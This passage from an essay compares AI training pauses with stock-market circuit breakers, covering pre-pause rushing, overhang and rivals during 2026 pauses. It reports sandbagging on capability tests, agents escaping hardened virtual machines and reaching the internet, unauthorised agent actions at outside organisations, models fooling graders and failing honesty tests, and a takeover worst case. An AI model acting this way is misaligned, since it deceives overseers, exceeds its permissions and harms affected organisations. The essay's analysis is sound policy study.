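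The research on those two days is divided. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in both the index and individual stocks. They also found that, for the few stocks rising towards their daily price ceilings during the collapse, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold by one measure when the index came within 3% of triggering the circuit breaker. According to Sifat and Mohamad's survey, Hao's study of the same events found no magnet effect. With only two days to study, the result can easily depend on the choice of method.

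### The American halts

The first American market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, raised the same suspicion. The Dow reached the second limit 24 minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says people in the industry thought afterwards that the closeness of the two limits and the threat of an early close might have added to the selling. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee, worried by what had happened in China, proposed moving the first American limit from 7% back to 10%.

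The exchanges kept the first threshold for halting trading at a 7% fall, and in March 2020 the S&P 500 fell that far four times. In Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), critics repeated the complaint that a fixed percentage encourages nervous investors to dump their shares before the halt. The working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the evidence did not support such a magnet effect at 7% or 13%.

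| Date in March 2020 | Time the index reached 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reasoned that the index was not settling at either limit, because it kept falling after the 7% halts but never reached 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and then turned back without triggering a halt. The argument works fairly well for the 13% limit, since the index came within a percentage point of it on 16 March without reaching it. It is weaker for the 7% limit, because a magnet effect speeds up a price's move toward a limit but doesn't determine where the price goes after the halt.

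The halts of 9, 12 and 16 March are also poor tests, because they began within six minutes of the market's opening, and the one on 16 March began after one second. The bad news had arrived overnight, and traders had almost no time to rush before trading stopped. 18 March was the only day the index slid for a couple of hours before the halt, as it does in the theory.

The World Federation of Exchanges examined the same four halts and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them, the opposite of a panic. Its members run the circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the answer, but *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in nine halts across six countries in March 2020. Prices sped up as they neared the limits, yet in most cases trading volume fell. Prices can fall faster because buyers have stepped back, even without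 a rush of sellers.

Chen and colleagues tested their model on every approach to the American limits between 2013 and 2020, using trades in S&P 500 futures, which gave them a much larger sample than the handful of actual halts. Vereckey reports that volatility rose faster and faster as the limit got closer and that trading increased too, which is consistent with the model. But markets usually become more volatile as they fall, with or without a limit ahead, so some of the pattern may be momentum.

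### Thirty-three studies

Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies of the magnet effect, 21 of which found one. Studies that used only daily prices, which can't show what happened in the last minutes before a limit, found the effect no more often than the others. Seven of those 12 studies found it, compared with 14 of the 21 that used prices from within the day.

The results vary widely by market. All three Turkish studies found a magnet effect. The nine Chinese studies split four to five. Three early studies of American and Japanese futures found no magnet effect, perhaps because someone locked out of one futures contract can often trade a close substitute.

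In two of the best-known studies, Cho and colleagues (2003) found a magnet effect in Taiwanese stocks in 1998 and 1999, while Abad and Pascual (2007) found none in Spanish stocks between 2001 and 2006. The rules may explain the difference. A Taiwanese stock could stay at its limit for the rest of the day, while a Spanish stock that reached its limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes, so Spanish traders had less reason to fear reaching it. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges, and the survey lists it among the studies that found no effect. But the survey also lists positive results for the five-minute halts on Nasdaq and the short interruptions in London, so keeping a halt short does not always prevent the effect.

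Some researchers have found that limits can repel prices. Arak and Cook saw mild signs of this in US Treasury bond futures, where prices that had moved a long way overnight tended to reverse. Brogaard and Roshak compared American stocks with and without a halt rule and found that well-informed traders avoided pushing prices close to the limit.

Experimenters can supply the missing comparison by running the same laboratory market with and without a halt. In one such experiment, Ackert and colleagues found that traders hurried their orders when a halt seemed imminent. This shows that people can react this way, though laboratory participants have less at stake than fund managers.

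The evidence suggests that the magnet effect is real in some markets and negligible in others. It seems most likely when a halt would be long and the price limit is narrow relative to the market's usual price swings. Traders also have to be able to act before the halt, and they can sell in a fraction of a second.

### A pause with a date

Nobody has yet announced a pause in frontier training in advance, so a rush before one is only a prediction. If developers knew the date of a pause, how much they rushed would depend on what they would lose by waiting and how much work they could bring forward.

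Exempting runs that are already under way avoids wasting work in progress, but it could make the rush before a pause much worse. Suppose a 42-day pause starts on 1 March 2027, and a developer had planned to begin a large run on 15 March. The pause would delay the start until 12 April. If existing runs are exempt, the developer can start on 28 February instead, 43 days earlier. If the pause stops every run, starting on 28 February gains the developer only one day of training.

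A company that sets its own rules for a pause can also rush to relabel its work as exempt before the pause begins. Anthropic's summer pause covered only non-essential training, and the company decided what was essential. With a month's notice, the managers of every run would have time to argue that theirs was essential.

Developers could also stockpile training data before a pause. Much of this data now comes from other models, which write problems, attempt them and produce worked answers. The simplest proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would bar companies from improving frontier models for a while and let them use their computers only to serve outside customers. The paper lists data generated ahead of time as one of the plan's biggest weaknesses. A company could generate data during the notice period and train on it after the pause. Inspectors who checked only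 what the computers did during the pause would not detect this.

Computing power limits how much extra training a developer can do before a pause. A trader can sell an entire holding at once, but a developer's chips are already busy, so it can train more only by taking chips from other work. Suppose a company uses 50% of its computing power for training, 30% for customers, and 20% for safety tests, experiments and other work that can wait. When it hears of a pause, it moves 15 percentage points from the last group to training. Training then gets 65%, so each day of notice produces an extra 0.3 days' worth of ordinary training. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how to compare the length of the notice with the length of the pause.

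| Notice | Extra training before the pause | Share of a 14-day pause cancelled | Share of a 42-day pause cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.2 days' worth | 30% | 10% |
| 42 days | 12.6 days' worth | 90% | 30% |

With six weeks' notice, this company could offset nearly all of a two-week pause by postponing other work and training more beforehand. It would lose little by doing so, because many of its computers would be free for the postponed work once training stopped. Short pauses are therefore easy to offset, although they also give a company less reason to try.

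The rush could make training less safe if the company puts off safety tests until the pause. It would train faster and test less in the weeks beforehand, so the pause would have concentrated the same risk into a shorter period.

The rush would probably be smaller than the table suggests. Before a large run, engineers spend months choosing the data, fixing the software and testing the design at smaller scale. Starting before they are ready could waste weeks of time on very expensive equipment. A run designed for a certain number of chips also can't always make good use of more. With a few days' notice, a company could therefore do little more than generate extra data, but with several months it could rearrange its whole schedule.

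### Other deadlines

People have rushed to beat other deadlines, as the United States did with nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium. The evidence from the closest cases in AI is mixed.

In August 2023, press reports said Chinese internet companies had rushed to order about $5 billion of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because they expected the United States to tighten its export controls. The United States banned the sale of those chips to China that October, but about $4 billion of the order was for delivery in 2024. A developer that tried to squeeze in a large training run before a pause might also run out of time.

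Developers seem to have cared less about a deadline in Europe. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market got two more years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify, so it evidently did not think the extra time was worth launching slightly earlier. This is weak evidence about pauses, because the new duties were mostly about documentation and did not stop anyone from training, whereas a company that would have to stop work after the deadline has more reason to hurry.

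### A limit on capability

A triggered pause gives developers different incentives. If training has to stop when a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer gains nothing by reaching that score sooner, because that only brings on the pause. Capability also rises, so the limit is more like a price ceiling than a price floor, and in Chen and colleagues' model a ceiling holds the price back.

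A developer that wants to avoid the pause can slow down, which is what supporters of pacing want, or it can hide how capable its model is. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks inspectors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors check the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly. Running fewer tests, or running them later, would be harder to recognise as cheating.

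The best evidence so far is mildly encouraging. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the "critical" tier of OpenAI's safety policy, even though saying so was bad for its schedule. But OpenAI had written the policy and could decide how strictly to follow it. A company facing a legal limit would have less control over the consequences, and therefore more reason to stay quiet.

A capability limit can still attract developers if they profit from reaching it. Sifat and Mohamad describe a study of Chinese stocks in which large investors deliberately pushed prices up to the daily ceiling and sold the next day. In AI, a rule that stops everyone's training as soon as one developer crosses the limit could reward that developer if it can keep using its new model during the pause. Developers further behind would then have a reason to train as fast as they can before the leader sets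 off the pause.

Rules based on a model's age create a milder version of the same problem. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule rewards companies for finishing models early, even though it slows research overall. Anthropic's 14-day wait works on the same principle, although two weeks is probably too short to change anyone's plans much. However, the wait starts only when training ends, so staff could use unfinished copies of the model for research before then, unless the company forbids that too.

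### When nobody knows the date

A discretionary pause is hard to anticipate, as Subrahmanyam argued about trading halts. Most OpenAI staff could hardly have foreseen the company's 2026 pauses, since an accident set off each one.

Over time, though, people learn what leads to a pause. If every serious accident stops training for weeks, the employees running it have a reason to describe a strange event as minor, or to report it after the run has finished. Stock exchanges don't have a comparable problem because everyone can see the price. OpenAI's automatic alerts reduce the temptation because reporting no longer depends only on the people whose work would stop.

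An unannounced pause also catches safety teams unprepared, but advance notice to them may reach the people planning the next run. Developers can avoid most of this conflict by keeping tests and investigators ready all year.

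## What happens when training resumes

A developer that expects a pause can rush beforehand, but it can also make up lost time afterwards, because much of what goes into a model keeps accumulating during the pause. Suppliers deliver the chips the company ordered last year. Finished models keep producing data for the next one. Researchers test new methods in small experiments, and engineers plan the next large run. The developer can use all of this overhang as soon as the pause ends.

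### A simple model

Let *D* be the length of the pause in weeks, and φ the share of normal progress that continues in a form the developer can store. If a week of progress means whatever the developer would normally gain in a week, then

lasting delay = (1 − φ)*D*

jump on resumption = φ*D*

During a six-week pause with φ = 0.5, the developer's best model does not improve. When training resumes, three weeks' worth of progress can arrive at once, and from then on the developer stays three weeks behind where it would have been.

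| Share stored (φ) | Lasting delay from a six-week pause | Jump on resumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 weeks | None |
| 0.25 | 4.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks' progress |
| 0.5 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks' progress |
| 0.75 | 1.5 weeks | 4.5 weeks' progress |

Safety researchers get the full six weeks in every row. But the more progress the developer stores, the less their findings apply to the next model. At φ = 0.75, that model is four and a half weeks ahead of the one they studied.

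A large run takes weeks or months, so the stored progress shows up only when the run finishes, not at once. Suppose a company's computing power grows by 2% a week. After a six-week pause it has about 13% more, so a run that would have taken 84 days takes about 75. The 42-day pause therefore delays the finished model by only about 33 days, which makes φ about 0.2 from new chips alone. Better data and methods would raise φ further.

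In a partial pause, some progress goes straight into models that are still in training, so it is neither lost nor stored. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gains only two or three days, which implies that about 94% of normal progress continues in one way or another. Much of that progress comes from RL and other research going on now, so it will not all arrive in January. A partial pause therefore produces a smaller jump than a full pause, but also a shorter delay.

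### Why one large step can be riskier

Tests of one model are good evidence about the next only if the two are similar. OpenAI said that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. When models improve in small steps, a developer may notice a fault, such as a habit of fooling the grader, while the model is still too weak to do much damage. After a large step, the fault and the ability to do damage may appear in the same model. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need explicit plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected".

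One large step in capability could be riskier than several small ones. Suppose the risk of moving to a new model grows with the square of the gain, so a step worth *s* weeks of progress carries a risk of *ks*². Three one-week steps carry a total risk of 3*k*, while a single three-week step carries 9*k*. Safety work during the pause would have to cut *k* by two-thirds just to offset the larger step.

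Developers do not normally release models weekly, though. If a company's models arrive 12 weeks apart, a pause that stores three weeks of progress turns one 12-week step into a 15-week step. The risk per week of progress rises from 12*k* to 15*k*, so the safety work only has to cut *k* by a fifth to offset the increase. Nobody has measured how risk grows with the size of a step. If it grew only in proportion, the larger step would add no risk.

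A developer can also split the jump by training and testing an intermediate model before using the rest of its stored progress. The smaller runs that OpenAI continued in August, while its largest was on hold, served a similar purpose. This takes longer, and a company that has just lost several weeks may be reluctant to accept more delay.

### How much a developer can store

A common objection to the six-month pause proposed in 2023 was that it would create an overhang. Critics expected labs to gain more chips and better methods during the pause, then progress unusually fast once it ended. In February of that year, Sam Altman had argued that developing powerful AI sooner might make its arrival more gradual, because less spare computing power would have built up. The debate mostly concerned chips and pretraining. Developers have since found uses for their chips beyond pretraining, and other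 ways to improve their models.

Much of a company's computing power now serves customers. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can use chips freed by a slowdown to earn money this way or to do safety research. It can move them back to training when the pause ends, so using them does not by itself remove the overhang. But it could have used the same chips for training before the pause. Only chips that arrive during the pause add to the computing power it can train with, and six weeks of deliveries are a small part of a large company's stock.

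Some progress also depends on large runs. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a big one, and engineers often find out only by trying it. Researchers add promising ideas to their list during a pause, but some will turn out to be worthless. So φ probably falls as a pause gets longer. Researchers can spend the first weeks working through ideas from earlier runs, but after several months they would need results from a new large run to know what to try next.

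The argument for a large overhang depends mainly on better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, as saying that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently. Researchers who find a more efficient method during a pause can easily keep it until training resumes, then use it in every later run.

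Developers can also improve models they have already pretrained. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from RL. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If both models' scores are on that scale, the 22-point gap is worth about a year and a half of progress. A developer that pauses only pretraining could therefore still improve its models a lot.

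Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that a measure of pretraining does not count RL. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to push RL harder, and that labs could use the wait to find better ways to train.

Reassigning staff during a pause also affects φ. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. If they really stop working on capabilities, Anthropic will have fewer new methods ready to use in January. The same six-week pause would cause less lasting delay at a company that kept all of these employees preparing the next run.

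The most serious warning about overhang concerns much longer pauses. The AI Futures Project fears that an international agreement would leave a lot of computing power unused for improving AI, which it calls "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, developers could use all of that computing power to make extremely fast progress. The group considers this less of a problem for a slowdown within one country, which could not last as long anyway. A six-week pause would pose even less of a problem.

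### After the 2026 pauses

OpenAI released a more capable model soon after its first pause. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, dates the start of the release to 3 September, 16 days after the company said many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. The pause may have delayed the release, but OpenAI had not published a planned date.

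By 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Frontier training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The cancellation kept a model with known faults from the public, but it also meant that customers moved directly from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, a larger step.

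OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the largest RL run it put on hold in August went ahead. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report on the October restart, does not mention that run. The run may have restarted in October, or OpenAI may have redesigned or dropped it.

GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a score of 169, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, gave the new model 174 and reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

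| Change | Points on the index | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress during a six-week pause, if none is lost | 1.6 | 6 weeks |
| Jump after a six-week pause, if φ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Progress during both OpenAI pauses, if none is lost | 0.8 to 1 | 20 to 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | About 19 weeks |

The record rose by 5 points in 67 days, about twice as fast as the trend. Either a surge after a pause or an ordinary good release could produce a rise like this. Both companies had paused some training in the summer, and no one has published a forecast of what their models would have scored without the pauses. Even if OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all its progress, they would have lowered its score by no more than about a point, which is hard to detect when a single release can add five.

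Ordinary differences between versions of a model can be as large as the effect of a pause. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) looked at METR's graph of Anthropic's models on a related index. The models in each of two pairs, probably earlier and later versions of the same pretrained model, differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. The trend on that graph was 29 points a year, so a gap of that size equals about three weeks of progress.

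How fast progress appears to be also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures around the time developers began using more RL and letting models reason at length. A fourth measure, based on programming tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on, which may explain the difference. A surge after a pause might also appear only on the kinds of task the developer had been preparing to train models on.

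### OpenAI's two-year stall

A better example of overhang may come from before the pauses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

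METR analysed the record for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The pauses cannot have caused this change, because it began five months before the first pause.

An unplanned pause may have led to rapid progress once training resumed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Then, around March 2026, the company solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied the research it had accumulated to the computing power it had also built up, and the loss dropped quickly.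 gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations should have to beat this one.

At the old rate, two years of progress would lower the loss by 0.044. At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November. By this rough estimate, stored progress would explain well under half of the drop. gw's account can still be right if OpenAI's researchers were making progress more than twice as fast as its models were improving. This is possible because a company that cannot scale up its training cannot fully demonstrate what its researchers have learned. AI's growing role in research is another possible cause.

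If gw is right, a two-year stall produced a burst of progress lasting many months. A six-week pause is about one-seventeenth as long as that stall. The burst also looks less dramatic on broader tests, since the loss broke from its earlier trend but the Epoch index did not. On 5 December, METR proposed a hypothesis to explain this difference, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, so a model that predicts text much better may not be equally better at long tasks. If so, overhang in pretraining could also appear gradually, as developers learn to use the better model.

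### The nuclear test moratorium

The closest historical case is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States carried out 40 tests in the ten weeks between the offer and the deadline, more than half its total for the year. The last Soviet test before the moratorium was on 3 November.

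Neither country then tested for almost three years. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. On 30 October it tested the largest bomb ever exploded, with a yield of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

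| | 1958 | 4 November 1958 to August 1961 | September to December 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests | 34 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| American tests | 77 | 0 | 10 | 96 |

The Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests in the 50 months from the start of the moratorium to the end of 1962, or 33 a year, almost exactly its 1958 rate. Measured by number of tests, it had made up for the whole moratorium within 16 months of ending it, as if φ were close to 1. The United States averaged 25 tests a year, well below its 1958 total, though the rush to test before the deadline had inflated that total. In 1957 it had carried out 32 tests.

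Nuclear testing clearly resumed at a much higher rate after the moratorium, but the moratorium did not necessarily cause all of the increase. The Berlin crisis would have given both governments a reason to test more anyway. The number of tests is also a poor measure of how much the weapons improved, since designers could keep working throughout. The speed of the Soviet restart shows that preparations had begun well before the announcement. The United States was less ready to test in the atmosphere, so the two sides did not have equal overhangs when the moratorium ended.

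The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 lasted nearly three years, which left far more time for work to build up than a six-week training pause does. Its benefits came partly from diplomacy. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on the day the moratorium was due to start. They had not succeeded when testing resumed, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. A training pause that only gives one company time for repairs has no similar benefit to offset a surge afterwards.

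### What cannot be undone

Trading is often more volatile for a while after a halt, but then prices settle. If the reopening price was wrong, later trades correct it. Some investors lose money for good, but a wrong price does not create a new and more powerful kind of trader.

Resumed training produces a more capable model, which remains after the first unsettled weeks. The developer can delete it, or withdraw it from use as OpenAI did with the model behind the Hugging Face breach, but only while the developer controls every copy. If someone steals the weights, a later pause won't get them back. The developer also still knows how to train such a model.

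Some harm happens before anyone can respond. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, BNN Bloomberg reports. The organisations can repair their systems, but they cannot undo an agent's access to private data. In the worst case, an AI system could take control from people permanently. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that risks have to be assessed in advance, because an assessment made after an irreversible failure is useless.

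The same group's figures show why a delay alone does little about this kind of risk. For the sake of example, it considers a limit of 1% a month on the risk that each of three frontier companies may take. If all three stay at that limit for 17 months, the total risk is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

where 51 is the number of company-months. Suppose all three pause for six weeks, run no risk while they are paused, and then carry on as before. The total is still 40%, only six weeks later. If what they learn in the pause lets them cut the monthly risk to 0.9%, the total falls to about 37%. The benefit comes from the lower risk after training resumes, and a large jump in capability could cancel it by pushing the monthly risk back up.

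Work done during a pause can also last after training resumes. The agents that OpenAI used to test its new training environment escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. After OpenAI told Brotli's developers, they released a corrected version, which protects other people's systems whether or not OpenAI's next model is safe.

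## Activity that moves elsewhere during a pause

A pause stops only the work it covers. While OpenAI kept its largest RL run on hold in August 2026, its staff continued smaller runs, and the pause did not restrict its rivals in the United States and China. If the paused work moves elsewhere, the pause gives one company more time but does little for anyone else.

### When one market stops

Traders who are locked out of one market look for another where they can make nearly the same trade. Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper, which explained why traders might sell early to beat a halt, also considered an asset that trades in a large main market and a smaller secondary one. When the price in the main market nears its limit, traders who can't risk being stuck move their orders to the secondary market. Prices in the main market become less volatile, so an official who watched only that market would think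 the rule was working. But trading there also becomes harder, and both trading and volatility increase in the secondary market.

Brugler and Linton found that trading halts in London helped keep trouble from spreading to linked assets when markets were falling, but had the opposite effect when markets were rising. Their data came from July and August 2011, a turbulent period.

Halting linked assets separately can do more harm. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges automatically halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, mostly funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning they often couldn't, because trading had halted in the fund but not in its holdings, or the reverse. At their lowest points, two funds that tracked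 the S&P 500 were down 8% and 26%. The index never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

American market-wide halts avoid this mismatch by stopping stocks, options and stock-index futures together. They also have to cover every exchange, because the same stock trades on more than a dozen of them. If only one closed, computers would send its orders to the others almost instantly.

A national regulator can't stop trading abroad. When China's circuit breaker closed the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges on two days in January 2016, shares in many Chinese companies kept trading in Hong Kong, as did futures on Chinese stocks in Singapore. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied spillovers between two kinds of share on the mainland exchanges, A shares priced in yuan and B shares priced in foreign currency. They concluded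 that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility and speculation. Both were days of panic, so it is hard to tell how much of this the halts caused, a problem shared by other research on them.

### What rivals did in 2026

OpenAI's first pause looked like a chance for Anthropic to pull ahead. On 14 August, Anthropic said its safeguards meant it did not need to pause. It also disclosed in its risk report that it had a stronger model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought that if Anthropic kept going while everyone else slowed down, it would probably be first to build AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.

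Anthropic also paused some training that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped the higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models, along with outside cybersecurity tests of those models. By 1 September most of the RL had resumed, and the remaining environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic's August statement did not quite contradict this, because it was about whether its models' growing abilities called for a pause, but readers would have thought Anthropic was training at full speed.

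The two leading developers had therefore both stopped some RL during the same summer, apparently without any agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. The comparison also suggests a danger, because cars bunch up behind a safety car and the leader has lost its advantage when the race restarts.

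Competition for customers continued. Anthropic launched new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in early September, as OpenAI prepared to release Astra with its strongest hacking abilities reserved for trusted testers. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the new versions addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Not every large company wanted to take advantage of the lull. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier, though each company had invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

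Leaders of four of the biggest AI developers came closest to a joint position on 12 September, when they all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei published an essay calling for frontier development to slow down. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division and had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed working through.

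Those details included how much slower to go and when to start. Altman did make one firm promise, to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Going further together could be illegal because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law. AI companies might therefore need a regulator's permission to stop together, whereas stock exchanges are required to do so by their regulator.

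When OpenAI paused again later that month, none of the other three developers seems to have announced a pause of its own, though none had promised one.

爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that on 30 November, the day Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to limit how far it may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a matching delay.

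### How much of a lead a pause uses up

In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that is three months ahead would lose almost half its lead if it stopped completely for six weeks while its rival kept going.

The lead can be much smaller than that. When OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on the Epoch index in November, only about a week separated the two companies, and a complete six-week stop would have set a company back by several times that gap.

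A company loses only as much of its lead as the pause actually delays its progress. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's partial pause delayed its progress by two or three days.

| Lead over a rival | Used up by a complete six-week stop | Used up by a delay of 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 3% |
| 6 months | 23% | 1% |
| 12 months | 12% | Under 1% |

If that estimate is right, Anthropic has risked very little of its lead. A stricter pause would cost more of it.

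A pause also uses up a company's lead, so six weeks taken now will not be available later, when a more dangerous model may need testing. The AI Futures Project would save most of the slowdown for the period when AI has taken over much of AI research, because going too fast will be more dangerous then and better models will be able to help with safety work. The group still sees some value in starting early, because companies and governments would learn how to manage a slowdown, and because a government that waits for the critical moment may change its mind or recognise that moment too late.

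Rivals that pause for the same length of time keep their relative positions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay may only have restored the two companies' relative positions. That would be partly luck, since OpenAI stopped because of an accident.

### Whether a pause hands the lead to China

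The most common objection to an American pause is that Chinese developers would keep going. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued on 12 September that a slowdown would let adversaries who don't share the American companies' worries catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in their own favour.

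Many people inside the American companies share the concern about China. Axios reported that labs and policymakers feared giving up the frontier to a country whose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and warned that Chinese projects will pull ahead if they exceed that limit.

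The room for a pause depends on the size of the American lead over China. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead in capabilities at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

Catching up would take longer than the present lead because Chinese developers get a lot of their progress from American work. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy. At the middle of the range, a six-month gap would take a year to close, which implies that Chinese developers would move at about half their present speed.

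*America First*, an essay on competition in open models, suggests that coordinated pacing by American labs would probably slow open models abroad too, but it presents this as speculation.

This effect would probably be weak during a short pause. Chinese developers would still have plenty of existing American models to copy in the first six weeks, so they might hardly slow down. Even so, six weeks is only about a third of a four-month lead, or a sixth of an eight-month one, so one complete pause of that length would not give China the lead. Three in a row would use up a four-month lead, so the objection is much stronger against repeated pauses or a year-long slowdown.

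A pause could even protect the lead if the company uses it to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep a determined government out of their systems. If they race to build a very capable model and China then steals it, they lose their lead at once. This argument applies to Anthropic's delay if the company succeeds in protecting its model weights.

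The United States can also slow China down or speed itself up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei supports keeping export controls on chips while seeking an agreement on safety. The AI Futures Project argues that American developers could return to full speed if China were about to take the lead. That would work best for a developer that had kept its next training run ready, but keeping a run ready would also build up the most overhang.

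### Work that moves within a company

During a pause, work can move within a company as well as to its rivals. The company can switch its chips and researchers to whatever work the pause allows, and every pause in 2026 allowed a good deal.

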